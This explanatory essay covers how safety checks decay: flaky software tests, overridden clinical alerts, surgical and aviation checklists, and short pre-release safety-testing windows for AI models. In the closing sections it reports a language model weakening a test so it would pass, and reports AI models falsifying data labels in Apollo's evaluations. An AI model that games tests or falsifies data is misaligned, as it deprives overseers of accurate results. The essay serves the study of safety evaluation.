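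The difference comes from the 102 respondents who worked at BMW, whose scores were 2.54 for failures and 1.54 for passes. The other 233, recruited online, reran passes slightly more often than failures, but that gap could easily be chance. Nearly all the BMW respondents used continuous integration, compared with a third of the online group, and they saw flaky failures more often. The habit may develop mainly where people regularly get automatic test results.

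Rerunning only the failed tests biases results toward passing. A rerun can turn a real failure into a pass, but nobody reruns a false pass to see whether it will fail.

Some of the people Habchi and colleagues interviewed said that once a suite was unreliable, their coworkers became more willing to add flaky tests and to accept gaps in what the suite covered. An engineering manager said that people came to believe they could introduce intermittent bugs "and get away with it." Another interviewee, asked how her team detected its flaky tests, said they appeared at the customer's premises. After a customer complained, she reran the relevant test many times and reproduced a real memory problem.

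These stories come from 14 people who answered an invitation to talk about flaky tests, and those people may have had more trouble than most. Gruber and Fraser cite some evidence of harm in Firefox, where builds with failing flaky tests received more crash reports than the average build. People may have ignored failures that pointed to real bugs, but badly written parts of the browser could also have caused both the flaky tests and the crashes.

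Developers at Google sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that their code had caused it, according to Micco, who compared this to airline pilots ignoring a cockpit alarm. It is plausible that people dismiss more failures as a release date approaches, but neither Gruber and Fraser nor Habchi and colleagues asked about that.

### What Chromium would have missed

The most detailed evidence on the consequences of ignoring flaky tests comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) draws on the results of 10,000 consecutive Linux builds between March and December 2022. The builds ran about 210,000 different tests and produced more than 1.8 million failures.

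Chromium reruns a failed test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and the failure does not block the build. If all six runs fail, the build fails, and Haben and colleagues counted the failure as a sign of a real fault. By that measure, about 99 percent of the failures were flaky. Every build had at least one flaky test, and the average was 178.

Because rerunning tests takes a lot of time and computing power, researchers have built programs to predict which tests are flaky. Haben and colleagues tested a popular kind that uses the words in a test's code, such as commands to wait. They trained it on the first 8,000 builds, then used it to classify the failures in the last 2,000. When it labeled a failure flaky, it was right 99.2 percent of the time, but it also labeled 1,768 of the 2,320 real failures (76.2 percent) as flaky.

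Both figures can be true because real failures were rare. The last 2,000 builds had 217,503 flaky failures, so a program that labeled every failure flaky would have been right 98.9 percent of the time while missing every fault. The predictor's precision, the share of its "flaky" labels that were correct, was 99.2 percent because only 1,768 of those 216,836 labels were wrong.

The predictor would still have saved a lot of work. Developers who looked only at the failures it did not label as flaky would have had 2,987 to examine instead of about 220,000, and the share of real failures among them would have been 18 percent rather than 1 percent. A team in a hurry could easily think this worthwhile.

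Haben and colleagues also trained predictors on individual failures instead of on tests. The first dismissed 20.3 percent of the real failures but left developers with about 19,000 false alarms, up from 2,435. Adding each test's running time and history of flakiness cut the false alarms to about 2,800 but raised the share of real failures dismissed to 42.3 percent.

Flaky tests also find faults, so even a perfect list of them would not have solved the problem. Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault in at least one build, 897, or 38 percent, were flaky in another. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds with a real failure, every test that revealed a fault had flaked in some earlier build. If the team had ignored every test that had flaked before, nothing would have blocked those 1,766 builds.

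These numbers are less exact than they look. Haben and colleagues describe their results as shares of "regression faults," but they counted failing tests, and one fault can make many tests fail, so the share of faults missed could be higher or lower than 76.2 percent. Some of the "real" failures were probably false. A flaky test that fails half the time will fail six times in a row in one build out of 64, and the average build had 178 flaky tests. Such tests would count as both flaky and fault-revealing, so the 38 percent may be too high. The point about precision still holds, because it depends only on real failures being rare.

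### What reruns let through

Chromium's six-run rule also lets some real faults through. A fault may appear only sometimes, for example when two operations write to the same memory at once. If it makes a test fail in half of its runs, the chance of six failures in a row is (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. In the other 63 cases, at least one run passes and the system labels the test flaky.

Other companies require fewer failures before reporting one. Microsoft's system reruns a failed test once by default. Google's engineers could mark a test as flaky, and it then reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. The table applies these rules to the earlier example, in which each of 100 tests fails falsely in 1.5 percent of runs and one change in 100 has a real fault. The second column assumes that a real fault makes its test fail every time, and the last two cover faults that make it fail only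 some of the time.

| Failures in a row needed to block a change | Red results that are real | Chance of missing a fault that appears in half of runs | Chance of missing a fault that appears in 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 (Microsoft) | 31% | 75% | 19% |
| 3 (Google) | 97% | 88% | 27% |
| 6 (Chromium) | almost 100% | 98% | 47% |

If a test counts as failed only when every run fails, two or three runs are enough to make failures believable again. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, since a rerun on the same overloaded server may well fail for the same reason. Requiring more than three runs makes failures only slightly more believable and lets through many more intermittent faults.

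Each new build is another chance to catch an intermittent fault, but under the six-run rule it takes about 44 builds to reach a 50% chance that the fault has blocked at least one. By then, developers have to search 44 builds' worth of changes for the cause.

Reruns also take time. Micco gives the example of a 15-minute test that takes 45 minutes to fail three times. At SAP, some tests of the whole database take hours, and each failure triggers three more runs. Habchi and colleagues cite estimates that Google spent 2 to 16 percent of its testing budget on rerunning flaky tests. Micco also noticed that the three-failure rule encouraged developers to ignore flakiness in their own tests until it was so bad that the tests failed three times in a row.

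### Quarantine

A team can also quarantine a flaky test until someone repairs it. When a test at Google became too flaky, a tool automatically quarantined it and filed a bug report for the developers. The release could then go ahead, but Micco warned that quarantine "could easily mask" a real bug in the product.

The practitioners whom Habchi and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts. One called quarantine dangerous because people can overuse it, and then the number of working tests suddenly drops. Another said quarantine moves the problem from the developer, who no longer sees the failure, to the user, who may get the bug.

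Microsoft's system keeps a known flaky test from failing builds, but by default only for 30 days, to discourage developers from relying on suppression indefinitely. Between May and August 2019, it suppressed more than 218,000 failures in six projects.

GitHub reported an 18-fold reduction in flaky builds after it introduced a system for managing flaky tests in 2020. That means fewer false alarms, but the figure does not measure how many real faults got through. A company that judges its system by the number of failed builds will see the same improvement whether it has repaired the tests or started ignoring their failures.

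### How long flaky tests stay unrepaired

The best data on repair times come from Microsoft. Lam and colleagues found that developers had fixed 1,040 of the 2,089 flaky tests the system had detected, though this includes some tests that they deleted. The median time to close a bug report about a flaky test was 7 days, the same as for other bugs, but the average was 18 days, compared with 13 for other bugs. In one project, the median was 90 days for flaky tests and 11 for other bugs.

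These times cover only the half of the flaky tests that developers fixed. The rest were still open, and the system had been tracking flaky tests in the six projects for only about six months on average. Flaky tests that developers disable seem to fare worse, since developers re-enabled few of those in Kim and colleagues' sample.

Researchers can avoid this bias by testing successive releases themselves. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) identified 62 flaky tests across 23 releases of Qiskit Terra, a quantum computing package. Of these, 52 were flaky in more than one release, most commonly in five and at most in 14.

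One reason for the delay is that developers often can't reproduce the failure. Lam and colleagues ran 637 of Microsoft's flaky tests 500 times each and saw both a pass and a failure in only 119 of them. In one project, the typical test that failed did so once in 500 runs. To be 95 percent sure they had fixed such a test, a developer would need about 1,500 passes in a row.

Developers therefore often guess at a repair and wait to see whether the failure comes back. The most common repair for timing problems was to make the test wait longer. Lam and colleagues checked five of these repairs and found that in some cases the longer wait made no difference.

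Repair also competes with other work. According to *Understanding Flaky Tests*, flaky tests often get lower priority than tests that always fail, and developers need a manager's permission to spend time on them. This makes repair easy to postpone when a release is late, even though it may take little time overall. Parry and colleagues cite a company where repairing flaky tests took 1.28 percent of developers' time, and note that one repair can fix a whole cluster of tests.

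A team affected by a flaky test may need another team to fix it. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 649 projects in OpenStack, a family of open-source programs for running cloud services. It found 1,535 flaky tests that affected more than one project, and 55 percent of the projects had at least one such test. These tests lengthened code reviews and raised computing costs.

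AI tools can now repair some flaky tests. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) used language models at Uber to generate repairs for 47.6 percent of the flaky tests whose failures could be reproduced. Developers accepted 51.8 percent of those repairs, or repairs for about a quarter of these tests. The tool reran each repaired test, usually 1,000 times, before sending it for review, but a test can pass 1,000 times because it no longer checks anything important. In one trial, a language model that could not see the product's code stopped a test from flaking by making a required step optional. The test would then have passed even if the product skipped that step, which was the bug the test was supposed to catch.

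## How alarms and checklists turn into routine

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn that it interacts badly with something the patient already takes. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts and found that doctors overrode 46 to 96 percent of the alerts, depending on the study. For drug-interaction alerts alone, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined earlier results in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and found an override rate of 80 percent. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90 percent, even after adjustments that had greatly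 reduced the number of alerts.

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for such numbers. But people ignore warnings for different reasons, and sometimes they are right to.

### Overload and disbelief

People may ignore warnings because they get more than they have time to handle, or because they have learned that most are wrong. Both problems are called alert fatigue, but they need different remedies.

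If people miss warnings because they are overloaded, they should miss more on busy days or when several arrive together, and they should miss important ones along with trivial ones. Extra staff should help. If they miss warnings because they don't believe them, workload matters much less. People respond according to how often earlier warnings were worth acting on, so a system that gives only three warnings a day can lose their trust if all three are usually wrong. Trust would probably return slowly after a repair, because people would first have to see the system give some correct warnings.

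Under both explanations, removing useless warnings should help, because fewer warnings remain and a larger share of them matter. After one pediatric hospital retired irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent, which fits either explanation.

Staff can distrust alerts so much that the alerts no longer tire them. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said of the hospital's ineffective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there." A survey that asked staff whether alerts wore them out would probably miss this distrust.

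A simpler possibility is that people stop noticing any warning they have seen many times, even an accurate one. If so, the response to a new alert should start high and then fall as the alert repeats.

### What happens when reminders repeat

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested several of these predictions using records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of community health centers in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug warnings.

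About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Clinicians who got an above-average share of repeats accepted 17 percent of their reminders, compared with 25 percent for the others. After adjusting for other differences, Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance was 10 percent lower for every additional 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. It was also 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20 percent of reminders would be expected to accept 14 percent with one more per visit.

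Ancker and colleagues used repeated reminders as a stand-in for false alarms, because there were more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once had an 88 percent chance of overriding it again, compared with 52 percent for those who had accepted it the first time. This is consistent with clinicians disbelieving the alerts, since a reminder they have already considered and rejected is often useless the second time.

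The result for reminders per visit looks more like overload, but other findings don't fit that explanation. Clinicians who saw more patients in a year accepted reminders about as often as those who saw fewer. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, although overload should lead them to accept fewer. But a yearly patient count is a poor measure of how rushed someone was on a particular afternoon, and the records had no information on time pressure, so the study can't settle whether delivery pressure makes alert fatigue worse.

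Ancker and colleagues found little sign that new reminders lost their effect over time. Of the six they followed, only a flu vaccine reminder peaked early and then declined, and patients seen later in the season had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere. But they also cite a trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

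The study's main results compare clinicians with one another, so they do not show that any clinician's acceptance fell as reminders accumulated. A doctor with sicker patients gets more reminders and may have good reasons to put off a routine screening. Acceptance also varied by role, with nurse practitioners about four times as likely as doctors to accept drug warnings, though both groups accepted very few.

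### Warnings about code and computer security

Programmers get similar warnings from static-analysis tools, which examine code for possible bugs without running it. Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* All 20 thought the tools were useful, but false warnings and the way the tools presented their results discouraged people from using them. A vague warning takes longer to check, so disbelief and overload can make each other worse. Google limits how many false warnings such a tool may give its programmers.

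Analysts in security operations centers watch an organization's computers for signs of attack. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The practitioners described very high rates of false alarms, but most were "benign triggers," in which the tool had correctly detected something with an innocent explanation. For example, an alarm about a login from another country is accurate but useless if the employee is on a business trip.

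To fix this, the detector would need information about the trip. Making it more sensitive would not help, because it is already right about the login. Many drug warnings have the same problem, since the interaction may be real but the patient may have taken both drugs for years without trouble.

### When the override is correct

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break these drugs down. Clinicians accepted 40 percent of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, and 96 percent of the rest. Acceptance of these narrowly targeted alerts held steady from 2020 to 2024, at between 60 and 66 percent a year.

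Less selective alerts can be nearly all irrelevant. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers checked 382 alerts against patients' medical records and found that only 28 (7.3 percent) were clinically relevant. The sample covered drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher. Still, a doctor who overrode every alert in the sample would have been right 93 percent of the time, just as a programmer who ignores every failure from a flaky test suite can usually be right.

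But a doctor who is usually right to override an alert can still do harm in the remaining cases. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates at practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers judged 68 percent of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 overrides put patients at risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

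A high override rate therefore doesn't reliably indicate harm. The table uses figures Poly and colleagues collected from four studies. Its last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose, intensive care | 93% | 89% | 10 |
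| Drug interaction, primary care | 60% | 68% | 19 |
| Drug interaction, outpatients | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Dose for kidney patients, outpatients | 78% | 29% | 55 |

Doctors overrode the intensive-care alerts most often but made the fewest inappropriate overrides. The two studies of drug-interaction alerts found the same override rate but very different shares of appropriate overrides. Some of that gap may come from the reviewers, because each team developed its own criteria for what counted as appropriate.

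Few studies have examined whether patients were harmed. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined harm from drugs, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of the 44 studies they reviewed assessed any clinical outcome.

It is also hard to show that these alerts became less effective over time. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified how to measure alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts, which is at best a possible cause. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which is close to the definition of erosion. A single override rate can't show such a fall. If doctors at a hospital override 90 percent of alerts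 today, they may have done the same in the week the system was installed.

Ray and colleagues also argue that if fatigue alone caused overrides, people would override every kind of alert at a similar rate. They describe a study in which override rates differed by type. Drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides, though not the most overrides overall. The doctors in that study may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions. Showing them fewer alerts would not correct that, and it could remove a warning that a patient needed.

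### The surgical checklist

One of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding an alert is "will monitor." Selecting that reason takes much less time than monitoring the patient. Checklists have the same weakness, because ticking a box is easier than doing the step, and the record looks the same whether or not the step was done.

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. Members of the surgical team go through them aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. They introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that antibiotics have been given on time, and count the needles and sponges.

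*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 percent.

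The study was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could easily be chance. Complications at those hospitals fell from 10.3 to 7.1 percent, which is less likely to be chance.

Teams also kept missing steps. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety measures, including timely antibiotics and the sponge count. Teams carried out all six for 34 percent of patients before the checklist and 57 percent afterwards. If the checklist caused the whole fall in deaths, it did so even though teams still missed at least one measure for 43 percent of patients. Talking as a team may have helped as much as the individual steps, since none of the hospitals had routinely held team briefings before.

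### Ontario makes it compulsory

Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist. In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared a three-month period before each hospital introduced its checklist with one afterwards, using data on 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations.

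The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could be chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. No single hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths. Yet almost all of the large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 percent of operations.

One explanation is that many of those checklists were followed mainly on paper, not in practice. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* discusses this explanation in covering the study and an accompanying editorial by Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health. At most hospitals, a checklist coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether each checklist counted as complete, and the ministry published the hospital's percentage. A hospital could improve its published figure by recording more checklists as complete, even if surgeons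 took them no more seriously.

Another possibility is that Ontario had less room to improve, since about 61 percent of the patients went home without being admitted and a fifth of the operations were on the eye. But the death rate among admitted patients did not fall significantly either, going from 1.71 to 1.58 percent.

Some people objected that hospitals needed more time to learn the checklist. Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter comparison periods. They also found no difference between early and late adopters, though one might expect early adopters to have been keener.

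The checklist may still have saved lives in Ontario. The data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. If the observed difference was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations in the later period. But the range excludes the one-third fall that Haynes and colleagues saw in their high-income hospitals and the near-halving they saw across all eight hospitals. Either the first study overstated the checklist's effect or much of the effect disappeared when hospitals adopted it on a large scale.

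### Records and practice

The best way to find out whether people follow a checklist is to watch them use it. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that teams always completed the part before the incision. No team carried out every item, and teams completed an average of 4 out of 13.

Hospitals in Colorado also reported that the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested they used it inconsistently. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) then collected 854 direct observations at ten hospitals. They found that compliance fell short and varied between surgical specialties. In Switzerland, Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022) note in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*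 that hospitals often use the checklist too rarely or too poorly to get its full benefit.

These studies show a gap between recorded and actual checklist use, but they don't show that decay caused it. Some surgical teams may have treated the checklist as paperwork from the first day, especially if a ministry or an administrator imposed it on them. To show decay, researchers would need to observe the same teams repeatedly over several years.

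### The crash at Bedford

Aircraft record what pilots do, which makes it easier to catch a skipped check. On the night of May 31, 2014, the pilots of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with the flight controls locked. They had forgotten to release the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still so that wind can't damage them while the plane is parked. The plane ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, and all seven people on board died.

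Pilots are supposed to move the controls through their full range before takeoff, which would have revealed the lock immediately. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), data from the plane's recorder showed that the crew had not done a complete check before 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs. On the night of the crash, they did not discuss any of the five checklists that the plane's manual calls for before takeoff.

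The plane had a backup for the check the crew had stopped doing. If the gust lock was on, a mechanical device was supposed to stop the pilots from moving the throttle levers more than 6 degrees. Investigators tried it on nine other G-IVs and could move the levers three to four times as far. Gulfstream had shown that the design met the rules through a review of engineering drawings, and nobody had tested whether it worked. A working device would have kept the plane from gaining much speed, which the NTSB thinks would most likely have prevented the accident.

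The company that operated the plane had a manual that required pilots to complete checklists and threatened dismissal for willful violations. It had passed its safety audits, most recently in 2012, when the auditors confirmed that it had suitable checklists and that its pilots showed in annual simulator sessions that they could use them. The auditors did not observe a flight, though the NTSB concedes that the pilots might have followed the procedures more closely with an auditor on board. The chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that crews followed procedures, was one of the two pilots on the plane.

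The NTSB could not ask the pilots why they skipped the check, but it suggests that they had come to see it as unimportant after doing it many times without finding a problem. They had also flown almost exclusively with each other for years, so there was rarely anyone else to question the habit. The NTSB calls this "procedural drift," which resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

The NTSB did not blame a tight schedule for the habit. People can apparently stop doing a check without much delivery pressure if it rarely finds a problem and nobody notices when they skip it.

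### How common the habit was

The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), an industry group, to find out whether other crews skipped the check. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) analyzed recorder data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews did only part of the check before 15.6 percent of the flights and none of it before another 2 percent.

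The Bedford crew was therefore far from typical, but the practice was not unusual. The totals do not show whether most crews skipped part of the check now and then or a minority skipped it nearly every time, as the Bedford pilots did. The right remedy depends on which it was, because reminders might help forgetful crews but would probably do little for pilots who had decided the check was pointless.

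The true rate of incomplete checks was probably higher across business aviation. The sample came from flight-data monitoring programs, which only about 1 percent of operators had at the time, and operators that choose to monitor their crews are likely to be more careful than average. But NBAA counted a check as complete only if every control surface moved fully in both directions, so some partial checks may have been minor lapses.

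The study also shows how a fatal accident affected a routine check. Before the crash, crews skipped the check entirely on 2.8 percent of flights. After the crash and the NTSB's preliminary report two weeks later, the average fell to 1.5 percent, but by December 2015 it had risen to 2 percent. Partial checks did not decline noticeably, and total noncompliance was 17.7 percent before the NTSB's final report and 17.6 percent in the three months after it. Publicity about seven deaths seems to have made some pilots do at least part of the check for a while. This fits Rasmussen's view that safety campaigns work only as long as someone keeps them going.

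According to the NTSB, pilots at large airlines are less likely to develop private shortcuts because they regularly fly with colleagues they don't know, and two strangers need to follow the written procedure to work together. Even so, the NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, and crews intentionally departed from a procedure at least once on 49 percent of them.

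### Checklists that people keep carrying out

There is less evidence on what keeps a checklist working than there is that checklists fail. Haynes and colleagues followed their hospitals for only a few months after introducing the checklist, so their study can't show whether the teams kept using it properly. Their program did differ in some ways from a mandate like Ontario's.

Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader for the project and adapted the checklist to the way its staff worked. The researchers first measured how well each hospital carried out basic safety steps and told the local leader where the hospital fell short, so staff could see which problems the checklist was meant to solve. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals also used a special program or training to introduce their checklists, so holding a training session is evidently not enough. Urbach and colleagues note that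 the only later studies with benefits as large as those in the original trial included team training or a broader set of safety checks.

The eight hospitals also had full-time data collectors who did not treat patients and so had less reason than an operating-room nurse to record a missed step as done. The improvement did not depend on having an observer in the room, so the staff were probably not just acting differently because they were being watched.

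The NTSB recommends that one pilot read each checklist item aloud, the crew verify it, and the other pilot then answer. This makes it harder to skip a step without a colleague noticing. Surgical teams also go through their checklist aloud, but two people who have worked together for years can recite the answers without looking. Reading aloud probably works best when at least one of them is willing to stop and check.

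Reviewers can use independent records to find lapses that a colleague lets pass, but only if someone reviews the records. The Bedford jet's recorder held data from all 175 takeoffs, but the company had no program for reviewing it.

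## How much time AI models get for safety testing before release

AI developers run many of their safety tests between the end of a model's training and its launch, so these tests face the same time pressure as testing at the end of a traditional software project. External evaluators have the least control over the schedule because they can't start until the developer gives them a version of the model, and they have to finish by the developer's launch date.

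### The public record

Developers only sometimes disclose how long safety testing lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has the fullest list. Some entries may be wrong, because miclchen used an AI model to collect the figures from system cards and evaluators' reports and then spot-checked the results. Information on newer models comes from METR (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

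METR is a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own. Apollo Research tests them for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio studies biological risks. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its American counterpart.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Feb 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
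| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | METR | 12 days | miclchen |
| o1-preview | Sept 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About a week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2025 | AISI, Apollo | Less than a week each | miclchen |
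| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not stated | METR |
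| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By Sept 2026 | AISI | No access before release | Ticong |

The entries don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI said METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, while METR said it took three weeks. METR said its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, but it delivered preliminary findings ten days after it first got access. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

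Testing windows have not shrunk steadily. METR's windows for OpenAI's models grew from 6 and 12 days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025. AISI's windows for Anthropic's models went from less than a week to 8 days, then to 3 working days. Every window disclosed for 2026 is eight days or less, so windows may have become shorter since August 2025. But none of the 2026 figures are METR's, so the apparent drop could simply reflect which evaluators' figures were disclosed.

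Undisclosed testing windows could be shorter or longer than the disclosed ones. A developer that gave its testers two days has a reason not to mention it, but a developer might also not think to report a long test that went smoothly. Disclosed windows of about a week have been common since at least 2024. Even METR's three weeks with GPT-5 fell short of the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice treats as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

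A short testing window can be enough when a model has changed little. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on a model it had already tested. GPT-6 Astra was a bigger change, as the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and Apollo had three days to test it. Other outside groups also tested Astra, but OpenAI does not say how long they had.

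### What journalists reported

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. The information came from members of OpenAI's safety team, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024). One person on the company's preparedness team said the testing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held replied that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

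Yet external red-teamers had worked with versions of GPT-4o since early March, about ten weeks before launch, according to miclchen. Both accounts can be true if the red-teamers tried early versions at length while the company rushed its own tests near the end. The rush also left OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only limited time to analyze the results, and without enough time for analysis, a company can lose much of the benefit of testing even if it runs every planned test.

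In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but was giving testers only days with o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes the story, which relied on people involved in the testing and attributed the change to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. The report probably overstates the contrast. METR had at least 15 days with o3, so the shorter schedule did not affect every tester equally, and OpenAI was still recruiting its first outside experts for GPT-4 during that model's six months of testing.

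OpenAI had committed to checking whether its models could be misused after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a specialized subject such as biology. The Financial Times reported in the same story that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. If so, OpenAI had dropped the test for its newer models, which is worse than giving it less time.

OpenAI answered that automated testing had made its process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints, which are versions saved before the model is finished, because the company might release something different from what it tested. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

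Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some evaluators were getting days instead of weeks to test models. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and their usage was capped. Most of these evaluators are unnamed. They have an interest in asking for more time and better access, but they also have a reason not to complain, because developers give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side," former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios.

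The complaints that three newspapers reported over two years are decent evidence that launch dates put pressure on testing. But testers who had enough time are unlikely to contact a reporter, so the complaints are a poor guide to how much time testers have lost on average.

### How many runs fit into a window

OpenAI has a point about automation. One measured part of its automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. Completing that work in three days would take around 2,800 such chips. People could not try nearly as many attacks by hand, even over several months.

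The number of runs matters most for behavior that is dangerous but rare. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Testers can find the highest rate that is still plausible after n harmless runs by setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p. For large n the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

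If a model takes no harmful actions in 300 test runs, that supports only the claim that its rate of harmful actions is below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. It takes 3,000 clean runs to support a claim of below 0.1 percent. Even that is not very reassuring for a popular product, because if people give the model a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 harmful actions a day.

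Apollo's test of Astra shows how a test with too few runs can miss rare misbehavior. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 runs. A hundred runs were enough to expose the problem in Sol, but would have had an 84 percent chance of missing it in Astra. Even 300 runs would have had a 60 percent chance of missing it.

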